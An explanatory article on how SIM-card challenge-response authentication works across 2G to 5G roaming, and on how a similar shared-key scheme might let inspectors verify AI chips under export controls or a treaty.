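# SIM card authentication as a model for verifying AI chips with secret keys

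## How a SIM card proves its identity, and the question for AI chips

A SIM card is a small tamper-resistant chip, issued by a mobile operator, that lets a phone prove whose subscription it is using. When a traveller from Lisbon switches on her phone in Warsaw, a Polish operator that has no contract with her carries her calls and data. Her Portuguese operator pays the Polish one for them at what the European Commission's *Updated Questions and Answers* (2017) call the wholesale roaming price. A regulation caps that price for data within the European Union, and the cap falls in steps from €2 a gigabyte to €1 in 2027, according to EUR-Lex's *Roaming charges within the European Union*.

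The operator that issued the card is the home network. The operator whose network the roaming phone is using is the visited network, which the standards call the serving network. Before carrying any traffic, the visited network needs to know that the home network will pay the bill. The phone sends a subscriber number, but anyone could send the same number, so the subscriber must also be authenticated. Nakarmi explains in *Cheatsheets for Authentication and Key Agreements in 2G, 3G, 4G, and 5G* (2021) that authentication keeps customers from disowning their bills and fraudsters from using somebody else's identifier.

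The visited network makes this check without ever holding the secret it depends on. Operators have worked this way since the second-generation (2G) networks of the early 1990s, and the industry now serves 8.8 billion connections and 5.8 billion individual subscribers, according to GSMA's *The Mobile Economy 2026* (2026). Governments that restrict the export of AI chips have a similar problem. They want to check a chip in someone else's data centre, but they cannot safely share the chip's secret with everyone who might have to check it.

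### One secret in two places

A SIM card's secret is its long-term key, K, a random number usually 128 bits long. *3G Security; Security architecture* (2022), a specification from 3GPP, the body that writes the standards for mobile networks, describes K as "shared between and available only to" the card and the home network's authentication centre. This rule also applies in 5G, where the card must store the same K as the home network's key repository, according to the text that iTecSpec's *Key hierarchy, key derivation, and distribution scheme* reproduces.

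A phone cannot just transmit K as a password, because the visited network and anyone with a suitable radio receiver could pick it up. Instead, in a method called challenge and response, the network sends the phone a random number (the challenge), and the card computes an answer (the response) from that number and K.

As a toy example, let the key K be 37, and let the answer be the remainder when K times the challenge is divided by 101. The home network picks 58 as the challenge and calculates 37 × 58 = 2,146, which leaves a remainder of 25. It sends both 58 and 25 to the visited network, which passes only 58 to the phone. The card does the same calculation, and the phone returns 25, which matches the number the visited network kept. An impostor without the key has a one in a hundred chance of guessing the answer. Replaying a recording of the exchange the next day also fails, because the challenge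 is then 12 and the right answer is 40.

The visited network has done no cryptography in this exchange. It has compared two numbers.

But the toy scheme is insecure because multiplication can be reversed. Anyone who has seen 58 and 25, as the visited network has, can work out that the key is 37. Real systems therefore use a one-way function. It is quick to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the output to the key. The remaining attack is to try every key in turn. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine testing a trillion per second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

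In the standard's notation, with RAND for the challenge and RES for the answer, the card computes

RES = f2(K, RAND)

and the home network computes the same value in advance. Nakarmi, who works at the equipment maker Ericsson, notes that the choice of function is up to the home operator. The visited network need not even know which one it is.

### Tags and session keys

The answer is a kind of message authentication code, or MAC, which is a short tag computed from a message (here, the challenge) and a secret key. Only a holder of that key can make or check the tag. From 3G onwards, the home network also sends a tag made with K alongside the challenge, so the card can tell a real challenge from one that a fake base station invented. This tag also covers a sequence number, a counter that the card and the home network both keep, which the card uses to reject old challenges.

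Anyone who can check a MAC can also forge one, because both take the same key, so a home network cannot safely give K to its roaming partners. A partner that held K could answer any challenge as though it were the customer, in any country, and so could a dishonest employee or a thief who broke into its systems. There are hundreds of operators, and K would be only as safe as the most careless of them kept it. Home networks instead give the visited network data that it can use for a single check. *Extensible Authentication Protocol Method for 3rd Generation Authentication and Key Agreement (EAP-AKA)* (Arkko and Haverinen, 2006), an internet specification that reuses the phone method for other networks, lets a server store such data for later but forbids it to use the same data twice.

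Proving identity once, at the start of a call, would leave the rest of the call open to eavesdroppers. The card and the home network therefore also derive session keys from K and the same challenge:

CK = f3(K, RAND), which encrypts the traffic

IK = f4(K, RAND), which protects signalling messages against tampering

The home network gives the session keys to the visited network, and the card computes its own copies, so the keys are never sent by radio. The whole procedure is called authentication and key agreement, or AKA. *A Formal Analysis of 5G Authentication* (Basin, Radomirović and colleagues, 2018) describes the functions involved as one-way and completely unrelated to one another. The functions need to be unrelated because the answer RES travels by radio, where anyone can record it, and if RES helped anyone compute CK, the encryption would give little protection.

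This system requires some trust between the companies. 3GPP's specification assumes that the home network trusts the visited network to handle the one-time data securely, that the links between them are adequately secure, and that the customer trusts the home network. A visited network that leaks a session key exposes one customer's traffic for a while, but it can't expose K because it never receives it.

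### Signatures

Digital signatures use a pair of keys instead. The signer makes signatures with a private key and can publish the public key, which can be used to check signatures but not to forge them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a circuit that uses this property to let an AI chip run only with a valid licence. The public key would sit in the chip's wiring, and an attacker who read it out could check licences but not issue them.

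If SIM cards signed their answers, a visited network could check them without asking the home network to compute anything. The visited network would need a trustworthy copy of the card's public key, which it would usually get from a certificate, a signed statement identifying the key's owner.

In attestation, an AI chip proves its identity cryptographically and, in fuller forms, also proves what firmware it runs. Today this is done with signatures. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA fuses a private identity key into each of its data-centre chips and backs it with a chain of certificates. A large quantum computer would break the common kinds of signature, but not shared keys of adequate length.

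Signature schemes and shared-key schemes differ in who can check the reply, but both need a fresh challenge, since otherwise a chip's owner could replay an old report. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* includes, among the results a verifier can read, whether the random number in the report matches the one that went into the chip.

### From phones to chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but smugglers have found ways around the rules. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) cites an estimate that 100,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, though the figure is very uncertain, with a range from tens of thousands to a million. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in the article that the responsible US agency has no reliable way to learn where chips end up after the first export. A future treaty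 on AI development would make the problem harder, because inspectors from one country would have to check chips that belong to another.

The phone network suggests one way to organise such checks. The roles would map as follows.

| In the phone network | In a SIM-style scheme for AI chips | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SIM card | AI chip | Holds its own long-term key and computes answers |
| Home network | Key authority | Holds the long-term keys of all the chips and prepares one-time challenges and answers |
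| Visited network | Inspector | Sends the challenge and compares the answers, without holding any chip's long-term key |

To check a chip, an inspector would ask the key authority for a challenge and its expected answer, send the challenge to the chip, and see whether the reply matched. The inspector could be a treaty organisation or the regulator of the country where the chip is installed. The key authority could be the chipmaker, a government or a joint body, and the choice would matter a great deal.

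This mapping is an analysis and does not describe an existing programme. The closest published proposal is *Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes that telecom operators use SIM credentials in their own secure hardware to vouch for AI agents. It covers the agents, which are software, but not the chips they run on.

A visited network can check a phone without holding the phone's secret key. The question is whether inspectors or foreign regulators could check AI chips the same way and, if so, what they would have to accept from the key authority without verifying it themselves.

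A phone's owner wants the network to recognise the phone, because otherwise there is no service. Someone who has smuggled an AI chip wants to avoid recognition, and can unplug the chip from the network or refuse to pass on the challenge. A correct answer is good evidence about a chip, but no answer could mean that the chip was smuggled, that a cable is broken or that the machine is in a crate. A home network also has a financial reason to verify phones correctly, since it may have to pay for the calls if it vouches for the wrong one. A key authority for chips would not have to pay for such mistakes unless the rules required it.

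### Three things an inspector might want to learn

An inspector might ask which chip is answering, where it is, and what it is running. A SIM-style check provides direct evidence only of the chip's identity.

A correct answer shows that whatever replied could use K. In the phone network, that identifies the card but reveals little about the phone, since customers move cards between handsets. Handsets have their own serial numbers, but 3GPP warns that presenting one to the network "is not a security feature". A scheme for AI chips could not allow keys to move between devices, so the key would have to stay inside the processor. According to James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by AI Frontiers, NVIDIA's documents indicate that the existing secret key is directly on the chip, where it is very hard to remove. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*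 (2025) is more cautious, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could make other chips pose as that chip, and it is unclear how well the keys in NVIDIA's H100 chips resist extraction. A shared key would carry the same risk, and a thief could also target the key authority's copy.

Authenticating a chip does not show where it is. A visited network knows roughly where a phone is because the phone has to be within radio range of a base station, but a chip that answers over the internet could be anywhere. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that NVIDIA's signed attestation reports do not establish where the machine physically is. The usual proposal is for a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, to send the chip a challenge and time the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after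 10 milliseconds has come from at most 1,500 kilometres away, allowing for the journey out and back. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. Timing works only if the authentication is secure, since a stolen key would let a computer near the landmark answer for a chip on another continent. US lawmakers introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require some form of location check on exported chips.

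A SIM card's answer contains nothing about the software on the phone, so the phone network offers no precedent for checking what a chip is running. AI chips can already do part of this through attestation, which NVIDIA says proves that a chip is genuine and runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. A shared key could provide similar proof if the chip computed a MAC over the challenge and a fingerprint of its firmware. But genuine firmware can run either a weather model or a forbidden training run, and a treaty inspector would want to know which. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers chips that log their own activity for confidential analysis. It finds that this would give the fullest view of how chips are used, but that it faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, including suppliers whom one side does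 not trust. It also warns that insecure chips already in service might need replacing.

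## 1991 to 2008: visited networks receive ready-made challenges and answers

GSM, the European standard that became the world's main 2G system, went into service in 1991. In GSM, the home network does the cryptography ahead of time and sends the visited network an authentication vector, a package good for one check. The 3G and 4G standards kept this arrangement but changed the package's contents, mostly to fix weaknesses that a thief or a dishonest network could exploit.

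### The 2G triplet

A GSM authentication vector has three parts, so engineers call it a triplet. It contains a 128-bit random challenge (RAND), a 32-bit expected answer (SRES) and a 64-bit session key (Kc) that encrypts the radio link. The whole triplet takes up 28 bytes. The home network computes the answer and the session key from the customer's long-term key, using two functions named A3 and A8:

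SRES = A3(K, RAND)

Kc = A8(K, RAND)

When the traveller from Lisbon switches on her phone in Warsaw, the Polish network identifies her Portuguese operator from her subscriber number and requests authentication data from it. The Portuguese authentication centre picks several random challenges, runs A3 and A8 on each and sends back the triplets. The Polish network stores them and uses up one for each check. The card runs both functions on the challenge and gives the session key to the handset, while the Polish network gives its own copy to the base station.

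Home networks typically sent five triplets at a time, according to USECA's *Intermediate report on UMTS security mechanisms* (1999), which engineers from Siemens and Vodafone wrote while helping to design 3G. If the home network then went offline, the Polish network could still run five checks. If the traveller moved to an area covered by a different database, the old database would pass its unused triplets to the new one.

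A visited network could still run out of triplets if its link to the home network failed for long enough. The GSM security standard (3GPP, 2022) lets the visited network reuse old triplets when it cannot get new ones, and each operator decides how many times. The standard forbids reuse if the home network has replied that the customer is unknown or barred. Repeating a challenge makes replay possible, and a GSM card cannot detect the repeat because it keeps no record of the challenges it has answered.

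### Why operators could choose their own algorithms

A3 and A8 run only in the SIM card and the authentication centre, and the same operator controls both. The standard therefore fixes only the lengths of the inputs and outputs, and 3GPP's *C.2 Algorithm A3* leaves the function itself to the operators. A5, the cipher that encrypts calls, instead runs in the handset and in the visited network's base station. 3GPP's *Security related network functions* requires A5 to be common to all networks and phones, so that phones can roam.

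This freedom made repairs easier, because an operator that lost confidence in its version of A3 could issue new cards and update its own authentication centre without any changes to foreign networks. But the operator of a visited network could not tell whether the home operator had chosen well. The home operator also determined the strength of the session key. Under 3GPP's *C.3 Algorithm A8*, an operator whose function produced a shorter key filled the remaining bits with zeros.

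### Cloned cards

The GSM industry group offered its members COMP128, an example algorithm for A3 and A8, and many operators adopted it. The group did not publish the design. In *Global System for Mobile Communications*, Briceno and Goldberg describe how their team reverse-engineered the GSM algorithms and then looked for weaknesses in them.

In April 1998 Briceno, Goldberg and David Wagner announced that a weakness in COMP128 let them work out a card's long-term key by sending it many carefully chosen challenges and studying the answers. Anyone with the key could make a second card that answered every challenge correctly, and no visited network could distinguish it from the original.

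The attacker had to have the card itself in a card reader. In a message quoted in *Re: TIME Magazine on GSM cell phone crack* (Bogk, 1998), Goldberg estimated that the attack would take about 175,000 challenges. The team's card could handle 6.25 challenges a second, so this would take a little under eight hours. Wagner (1998), in the same mailing-list discussion, thought it "a bit premature" to conclude that anyone could do the same by radio.

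The triplet arrangement worked as designed here, and the visited networks leaked nothing, but the function that was supposed to be one-way failed. For 3G, 3GPP published an example set of algorithms called MILENAGE, which outsiders could examine. 3GPP still maintains the specification (3GPP, 2025), though operators may use other algorithms.

### Fake base stations

A GSM network authenticates the phone, but the phone does not check that the network is genuine. The phone will therefore answer a challenge from any base station that follows the radio protocol, including one that a criminal has set up in a van.

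The designers knew about this gap. According to *Security in the GSM network*, base stations were too expensive to build at the time for such attacks to be worthwhile, so the designers concentrated on preventing phone cloning and fraudulent calls. Equipment later became cheaper. *A Comparative Introduction to 4G and 5G Authentication* (2019), from the cable industry's research laboratory, CableLabs, describes a fake base station that draws phones away from their real network with a stronger signal and then sends them fraudulent text messages. Other fake base stations collect subscriber numbers that reveal who is nearby.

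A fake base station cannot predict the card's answer without the long-term key, but it can accept whatever the card sends. To defend against this, the phone needs evidence that its home network has approved the connection.

### The North American alternative

Operators in North America used another standard, IS-41, in which the equivalent of K is called the A-key. The home network can use the A-key to derive a secondary key, called the shared secret data (SSD), and give it to the visited network. The visited network can then make its own challenges and compute the expected answers.

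USECA describes how the home network creates a new SSD:

1. The home network picks a random number and combines it with the A-key and the handset's serial number, using a function called CAVE. The result is the new SSD.
2. It sends the random number and the SSD to the visited network, which passes only the random number to the phone.
3. The phone does the same calculation with its own A-key and gets the same SSD.
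4. The phone sends the visited network a challenge, which takes the new SSD to answer. If the answer is right, the phone stores the SSD.
5. The visited network challenges the phone in return and reports the result to the home network.

From then on the visited network can check the phone without help. It broadcasts one random number to every phone in the area, and each phone computes an answer from that number, its serial number, the SSD and, when the customer makes a call, the digits dialled. The phone and the network also each count the customer's calls, and the two counts soon differ if somebody is using a cloned phone.

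When USECA assessed candidates for 3G, it compared one that used vectors with another that used a temporary key, which worked much like the SSD. A thief who stole five vectors could pose as the customer five times, pose as the network five times and decrypt five sessions. A thief who stole the temporary key could do all of this without limit until the key expired or the phone registered again. But with a temporary key, a visited network would not need to contact the home network again while the phone stayed.

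IS-41 also prevents operators from choosing their own algorithm, at least when they share the SSD. The visited network then has to run CAVE itself, so every operator needs the same function. A GSM visited network needs no cryptographic function for authentication.

But IS-41 has the advantage that the visited network chooses the challenge, so it knows the challenge is new. A visited GSM network has to trust the home network to send new challenges. Phone operators have little reason to worry about this, since a home network that sent old challenges would mainly expose itself to fraud. A chip inspector who did not trust the key authority would have more reason to want to choose the challenge.

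IS-41 also has the home network check the phone's answer once, when the phone first registers in a new network, before the home network releases the SSD. This check does not prove that the phone is present. The home network has to trust the visited network's report of which random number it broadcast, so a dishonest network could forward an old number and answer that it had recorded. A network that already held the SSD from an earlier visit could also compute the answer without the phone, unless the home network had changed the SSD since then.

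### 3G: proving the network to the phone

The 3G designers kept GSM's ready-made vectors. 3GPP explains that it wanted as much compatibility with GSM as possible, so that operators could move to 3G gradually. USECA reports that the standards group also considered public-key methods but decided that the gains did not justify the extra complexity.

The designers now had to let the card check the network. They had the home network put the next sequence number into each vector, protected by a tag made with K. Two of the designs that USECA assessed had the card send its own random challenge instead, but a home network cannot answer a challenge before seeing it, so with those designs it could not have prepared vectors in advance.

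A sequence number gives the card slightly weaker assurance than a random challenge would, because the right answer to a random challenge must have been computed just now. A new sequence number shows only that nobody has used this vector on the card before, and the home network may have made the vector days earlier.

The home network starts each vector by generating a sequence number, SQN, and a random challenge, RAND. It then computes five values. Three are the expected answer, XRES, and the session keys CK and IK, which come from K and the challenge through the functions f2, f3 and f4 introduced earlier. The other two use f1 and f5, where ‖ means that one string of bits follows another:

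MAC = f1(K, SQN ‖ RAND ‖ AMF), the tag that the card will check

AK = f5(K, RAND), a key that hides the sequence number

The five parts of the finished vector are RAND, XRES, CK, IK and an authentication token called AUTN. The vector is between 544 and 640 bits long, depending on the length of XRES, compared with 224 bits for a GSM triplet. The visited network sends RAND and AUTN to the phone and keeps the rest.

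AUTN is 128 bits long and has three fields.

| Field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| SQN ⊕ AK | 48 bits | Carries the sequence number in hidden form |
| AMF (authentication management field) | 16 bits | Carries settings from the home network, such as which of several algorithms or keys the card should use |
| MAC | 64 bits | Shows that the home network made this vector and that nobody has changed the challenge, the sequence number or the settings |

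The first field hides the number to protect privacy. An eavesdropper who saw 5,017 on Monday and 5,018 on Tuesday could guess that both came from the same phone. The home network therefore combines the number with the key AK using exclusive or (⊕), which flips each bit of the number where the key has a 1. Repeating the operation with the same key restores the original number. For example, combining the four-bit number 1101 with the key 0110 gives 1011, and combining 1011 with 0110 gives 1101 again.

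When the card receives RAND and AUTN, it computes AK from the challenge and uses it to recover the sequence number. It then computes the tag and compares it with the one in AUTN. If the tags differ, the card stops the authentication. Otherwise, it checks whether the sequence number is acceptable. If it is, the card returns the answer RES and computes CK and IK.

An attacker might still obtain a genuine challenge and token that the phone has not yet seen, and send them later. The card would accept them, but, as USECA points out, the attacker would not know IK and so could not produce the protected signalling messages that must follow.

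The designers could not protect a 3G phone that still accepted 2G. USECA warned in 1999 that a false base station might pose to such a phone as a GSM network, which would not have to prove its identity.

### Sequence numbers that arrive out of order

USECA described the simplest version of the scheme, in which the card remembers the highest sequence number it has accepted and rejects any that is not higher. This rule is too strict for a real network.

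Suppose the highest number the card has accepted is 700. The home network sends vectors 701 to 705 to the part of the visited network that handles voice calls, and 706 to 710 to the part that handles data, because in 3G the two authenticate the phone separately. If the data side authenticates the phone first, the card's highest number becomes 706. The card would then reject all five vectors on the voice side, though nobody has misused them.

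The final standard therefore requires the card to accept some numbers out of order. 3GPP specifies that a card must be able to accept a number if it is among the last 32 that the home network generated, though the card may reject it for other reasons, such as age. To do this, the card must keep some record of the numbers it has already used.

This tolerance keeps a stolen vector usable for longer. Under the strict rule, it would stop working as soon as the customer authenticated with a newer one, but under the final standard an unused vector may keep working until the home network has issued enough new ones or an age limit has passed.

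The two counters can also drift too far apart. Suppose the home network's database fails and the operator restores an old backup, so that its counter drops from 710 to 650. The next vector carries the number 651, and the card rejects it. The standard then provides a way to resynchronise:

1. The card replies with a message called AUTS, which contains its own highest number, 710, in hidden form, and a tag made with K.
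2. The visited network forwards AUTS to the home network, along with the challenge it had sent.
3. The home network recovers the number 710 and sees that the card would reject its next vector.
4. It checks the tag, to make sure that the message really came from the card, and resets its counter to 710.
5. It sends new vectors, starting from 711, and the visited network deletes any old ones.

The visited network carries the repair message but cannot read the number or forge the tag. The counter will not run out in normal use, because it has 48 bits and would last about nine million years at one authentication per second.

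### Batches that nobody can recall

A 3G home network can send several vectors at once, as in GSM. The card now enforces the rule that each vector be used only once, which GSM had left to the visited network. If the visited network tries to use a vector a second time, the card rejects the sequence number. The standard allows one exception, which is that a network that has received no reply to a challenge may send the same challenge again until a response arrives.

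Sending vectors in batches saves time, since the visited network does not have to wait for a distant computer before every check, and it lets checks continue while the home network is offline. The visited network can also save vectors by reusing the session keys from an earlier check, because a phone that produces correctly protected signalling messages must still hold IK, which is enough to identify it. In USECA's formula, a batch of n vectors, each supporting m connections, covers n × m connections. The card stores a limit, set by the home operator, on how much traffic one set of keys may protect.

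Once the home network has sent a batch of challenges and answers, called authentication vectors, it cannot revoke them. In *Component-Based Formal Analysis of 5G-AKA*, Cremers and Dehnel-Wild describe the earlier protocols as forwarding up to five irrevocable vectors, and report Køien's argument that this requires too much trust between operators. If the home operator bars a customer or learns that a partner's database has leaked, it can ask the visited network to stop using the vectors, but it cannot delete them from that network's database, and the card will go on accepting them. For AI chips, the size of a batch would likewise determine how long an inspector could work without the key authority and how many challenges and answers a thief could steal.

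The home network also learns little about how the visited network uses the vectors. A 3G visited network must report each failed check, including the customer's identity, the cause, the address of the equipment that made the check and the challenge that failed. The home network can look for fraud in these reports, but it gets no proof that the phone answered in a successful check.

### 4G: adding the network's name

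A 3G card can verify that its home network made a vector, but not which visited network was meant to receive it. CK and IK depend only on K and the challenge, so they don't vary with the visited network. USECA had listed this as an advantage, because the home network could compute vectors before it knew which network would request them.

The drawback is that a card can accept a vector from the wrong network. Suppose the Portuguese operator sends five vectors to the network in Warsaw, and a dishonest employee there passes one to an accomplice who runs a base station in Prague under the name of a Czech operator. When the traveller arrives in Prague, her card accepts the vector because its tag is genuine and its sequence number is unused. The accomplice has the matching session keys and can read her traffic. According to Nakarmi, 3G did not cryptographically separate the keys of different roaming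 networks.

3GPP fixed this in its first 4G standard, in 2008. A 4G network asking for vectors includes its own identifier in the request, a 24-bit code for its country and operator. The home network computes CK and IK as before but does not send them. It mixes them with the identifier, SNID, to make a new 256-bit key, called KASME, and sends that instead. In outline:

KASME = KDF(CK, IK, SNID)

KDF is a key derivation function, another kind of one-way function. The phone computes the same key, using the identifier of the network it is connecting to. Both sides then derive their encryption and signalling keys from KASME.

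In the Prague case, the home network has used the Warsaw operator's identifier to derive its key, and the phone has used the Czech one. The two keys do not match, so the accomplice cannot read the phone's traffic or send it valid protected messages. He also cannot convert one key into the other, because he would need CK and IK, and he cannot recover them because the function is one-way.

This technique, verifier binding, puts the name of the party making the check into the key, so the key is useless to a party with a different name. It depends on the home network confirming that whoever asks for vectors under the Warsaw operator's name is that operator. It also does not stop a thief from using a stolen vector under the name it was issued for. If the base station in Prague broadcast the Warsaw operator's identifier, the keys would match again.

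Old 3G vectors were another problem because they contain CK and IK themselves, and anyone who has those can compute KASME for any network name. The home network therefore sets one bit of the AMF field to 1 in 4G vectors, and the phone checks for it before connecting to 4G. The tag in AUTN covers this bit, so a dishonest network cannot pass off a 3G vector as a 4G one by changing it.

In 4G, the answer (RES) still depends only on K and the challenge. The network's name affects only the keys that protect the traffic afterwards. That is enough for a phone network, which authenticates a phone in order to carry its traffic. But an inspector might want only the answer from a chip, and this form of binding would then provide no benefit unless the answer also depended on the name.

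The visited network also decides whether to accept the phone's answer. In 4G, the home network supplies the vectors but takes no part in this decision, which CableLabs lists as a weakness. If the Polish operator reports that the traveller is in Warsaw, the Portuguese operator cannot tell whether her phone is there or whether someone has requested vectors for a customer who never left Lisbon. Under the 5G standard of 2018, the home network checks the answer too.

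For each system, the table shows what the visited network receives and what the home network finds out. In all of them, the visited network can also read the customer's traffic, because it needs the session keys to carry that traffic.

| System | What the visited network holds | What it could do if dishonest | What the home network learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2G (GSM) | Triplets: challenge, answer and session key | Use the same triplet on a phone repeatedly, pass triplets to others, or report a phone that is not there | Which network asked for triplets and says it has the phone |
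| North American IS-41, with shared SSD | A secondary key that works until the home network changes it | Answer as the customer, or pose as a network to the phone, any number of times | The phone's answer at first registration, to a challenge that the visited network supplied, and the result of each SSD update |
| 3G | Five-part vectors, each good for one check | Pass a vector to another network, which could use it once under any name, or report a phone that is not there | Which network asked for vectors, and any failures it reports |
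| 4G | Vectors whose session key includes the network's name | Pass on a vector that works only under its own name, or report a phone that is not there | Which network asked for vectors, and its word that the phone is there |

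## 2018: 5G gives the decision back to the home network

A 4G home network had no proof that a customer was where a visited network reported, so a dishonest operator could bill for a visit that never happened. Asking the visited network for a copy of the phone's answer would not have helped, because the visited network had already received that answer in the vector the home network sent.

3GPP finished the first full version of the 5G security standard in June 2018. In 5G AKA, the new version of the 4G method, the visited network receives only a hash of the expected answer. It can use the hash to recognise the right answer but not to work it out, so it has to get the answer from the phone and forward it to the home network, which does its own check. This rule is called home confirmation.

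The standard includes a second method, EAP-AKA′, that also follows the rule. Phones and visited networks must support both, and the home network chooses between them.

### 5G AKA step by step

Two parts of the home network take part. A credential store holds the long-term keys, often in tamper-resistant hardware, and an authentication server deals with other networks. In the current specification, 3GPP (2026) sets out the exchange, which for the traveller from Lisbon runs as follows:

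1. Her phone encrypts her subscriber number with the home network's public key. It sends the result to the Polish network, with the home network's identifier in readable form.
2. The Polish network forwards this to the Portuguese authentication server and adds its own name. The server checks that the sender is entitled to use that name.
3. The credential store decrypts the subscriber number and makes one vector, which contains the challenge RAND, the token AUTN, the expected answer XRES* and a key called K_AUSF. It passes the vector to the authentication server.
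4. The authentication server keeps XRES* and K_AUSF. It sends the Polish network RAND, AUTN and HXRES*, the hash of the expected answer.
5. The Polish network passes RAND and AUTN to the phone. The SIM card checks the tag and the sequence number as in 3G, then gives the phone RES, CK and IK.
6. The phone computes a new answer, RES*, from these values and sends it to the Polish network.
7. The Polish network hashes RES*, compares the result with HXRES* and forwards RES* to Portugal.
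8. The Portuguese server compares RES* with XRES*. If they match, it reports success and sends the Polish network a session key, K_SEAF, and the traveller's subscriber number.
9. The Polish network sends the phone a message protected with a key derived from K_SEAF. The phone treats the authentication as successful only when it receives this message.

The Polish network forwards the answer even if its own comparison fails, and reports a failure if the phone never replies. The comparison still has some value, because the hash commits the home network to one expected answer before the phone replies. If the home network then rejected an answer that matched the hash, the Polish operator would know something was wrong.

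### Why the visited network cannot invent the answer

Basin and colleagues summarise the two formulas, leaving out constants and field lengths:

RES* = KDF(CK ‖ IK, SNname ‖ RAND ‖ RES)

HXRES* = SHA-256(RAND ‖ XRES*)

SNname is the visited network's name, and SHA-256 is a public one-way function that needs no key. The home network computes XRES*, its own copy of RES*, in advance.

A hash protects an answer only if there are too many possible answers to try. If the answer were a four-digit number, the Polish network could hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matched. Hashing only the older answer, RES, would also have been insecure, because RES can be as short as 32 bits. That allows about 4.3 billion values, and an ordinary graphics card could hash all of them in seconds.

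The designers avoided this problem by mixing CK and IK into RES*. The Polish network has neither key, so it cannot compute the candidates for RES* by trying every value of RES. It would have to guess the 128-bit RES* directly, which is as hopeless as guessing a 128-bit long-term key.

The session keys were already bound to the verifier, and putting SNname into the formula also binds the answer, which is what a chip inspector would need. If the phone computes its answer with a Czech network's name, the answer will not match the one that the home network computed for the Polish network.

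### The chain of keys

The session keys come from the long-term key through a chain of one-way steps:

K_AUSF = KDF(CK ‖ IK, SNname ‖ (SQN ⊕ AK))

K_SEAF = KDF(K_AUSF, SNname)

The visited network then derives another key, K_AMF, and makes its encryption and signalling keys from that. (This AMF is the part of the visited network that manages the phone's connection, and is unrelated to the AMF field in the token.) 3GPP's *6.2 Key hierarchy, key derivation, and distribution scheme* specifies who holds each key.

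| Key | Who holds it besides the customer's SIM card or phone | How long they keep it |
|---|---|---|
| K | The home network's credential store | For the life of the card |
| K_AUSF | The home network's authentication server | It may keep the key until the next successful authentication |
| K_SEAF | The visited network, which receives it from the authentication server | The visited network deletes it after deriving K_AMF |
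| K_AMF | The visited network | It can reuse the key for later connections |

Anyone who steals a key from this table and has the other inputs can compute the keys below it for that session, but not the keys above it. The network name begins with the characters "5G:", which keeps K_SEAF distinct from the 4G key K_ASME.

The chain does not protect old traffic if someone later learns K. Basin and colleagues point out that K is enough to derive all past and future session keys. An eavesdropper could record encrypted calls for years, steal the home network's database of keys and then decrypt the recordings.

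### One vector at a time

A 5G visited network cannot request several vectors at once or save one for later, which largely removes the problem of batches that nobody can recall. The home network may also reject an answer that arrives after the vector has expired. This design requires the home network to be online for every authentication, but the visited network can keep using K_AMF instead of authenticating the phone for every connection.

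After each check, the authentication server sends the subscriber's identity, the result, the time and the visited network's name to the credential store, which records them. This record stops fraud only if the home network uses it. When a visited network later asks to register a subscriber as present, the home network has to check whether that subscriber recently authenticated there.

3GPP's *6.1 Primary authentication and key agreement* suggests sorting roaming partners by how much the home operator trusts them. For the least trusted partners, the home network could require a new authentication immediately before each registration. It could accept a reasonably recent one from others and skip the check for the most trusted. The standard leaves this policy to each operator, so a home network can receive proof of presence without using it.

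A correct RES* shows that the card answered a challenge under the Polish network's name, but not that the card was in Poland. An accomplice in Lisbon could run a fake base station that broadcasts the Polish network's name and relays messages between the phone and Warsaw over the internet. If the phone connects, it computes the right answer for the Polish name, and the Portuguese server accepts it.

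Cremers and Dehnel-Wild cite a relay attack on 4G, found by Hussain and colleagues, that falsifies a phone's location. The 5G formulas do not depend on distance, so home confirmation could not replace timing for locating an AI chip.

### EAP-AKA′

EAP-AKA′ carries the same challenge and response over the Extensible Authentication Protocol, a general internet framework, and the SIM card does the same calculations. The visited network passes messages between the phone and the home network until the home network reports success and sends K_SEAF. It receives no hash to compare.

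The phone answers with the older RES, which does not include the visited network's name. The phone and the home network mix the name into two modified keys, CK′ and IK′, and use a key derived from them to put a tag on each message. Basin and colleagues explain that this ties the answer to the name indirectly.

For an inspector, EAP-AKA′ would be simpler, but the inspector would have to accept the key authority's verdict without any comparison of its own.

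### When the visited network gets the session key

Unlike the current text, the June 2018 edition (republished by the European standards institute as ETSI 2018) had the home network send the session key, K_SEAF, along with the challenge. The visited network therefore had the key before the phone had answered.

If the phone had encrypted its subscriber number, the home network withheld the number from the visited network until it had checked the phone's answer. The visited network could not provide service until then. Basin and colleagues believed this was meant to keep a dishonest network from learning the number before there was proof that the phone was there.

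The October 2018 edition (ETSI, 2018) removed K_SEAF from the first message. The home network now sends K_SEAF and the subscriber number only after it verifies the phone's answer, so a visited network that cannot produce that answer gets neither. The two best-known formal analyses of 5G AKA examined earlier versions, so some of their results need adjusting.

### What the formal analysis proved

Basin and colleagues worked through 722 pages of specifications to establish what 5G AKA was supposed to guarantee. They then modelled the June 2018 protocol in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exist within the model. The model treats the cryptographic functions as perfect, so it would not detect a weak one such as COMP128.

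The model allows any number of phones, visited networks and home networks to run any number of sessions. The attacker controls all radio traffic. The researchers also let the attacker steal long-term keys or take over the channel between visited and home networks, and looked for the minimum that had to stay secure for each guarantee to hold. Tamarin took about five hours to produce all the proofs and attacks.

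The researchers found that some of the standard's goals were too weak. It did not require the parties to agree on the session key. It also required too little proof that a phone was present, since a phone that had once used the Polish network could meet the formal requirement without being there now. They tested a stronger goal, in which the home network and the phone agree on a new session key, and each session on one side matches exactly one on the other.

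The table gives the main results for agreement on the session key. The two results that depend on the channel also rest on the assumption that the channel ties each reply to the right session.

| Who wants assurance | What it wants to know | What must stay secure | Does the phone need to see the key in use first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home network | The phone took part in this session, under this visited network's name | K | No |
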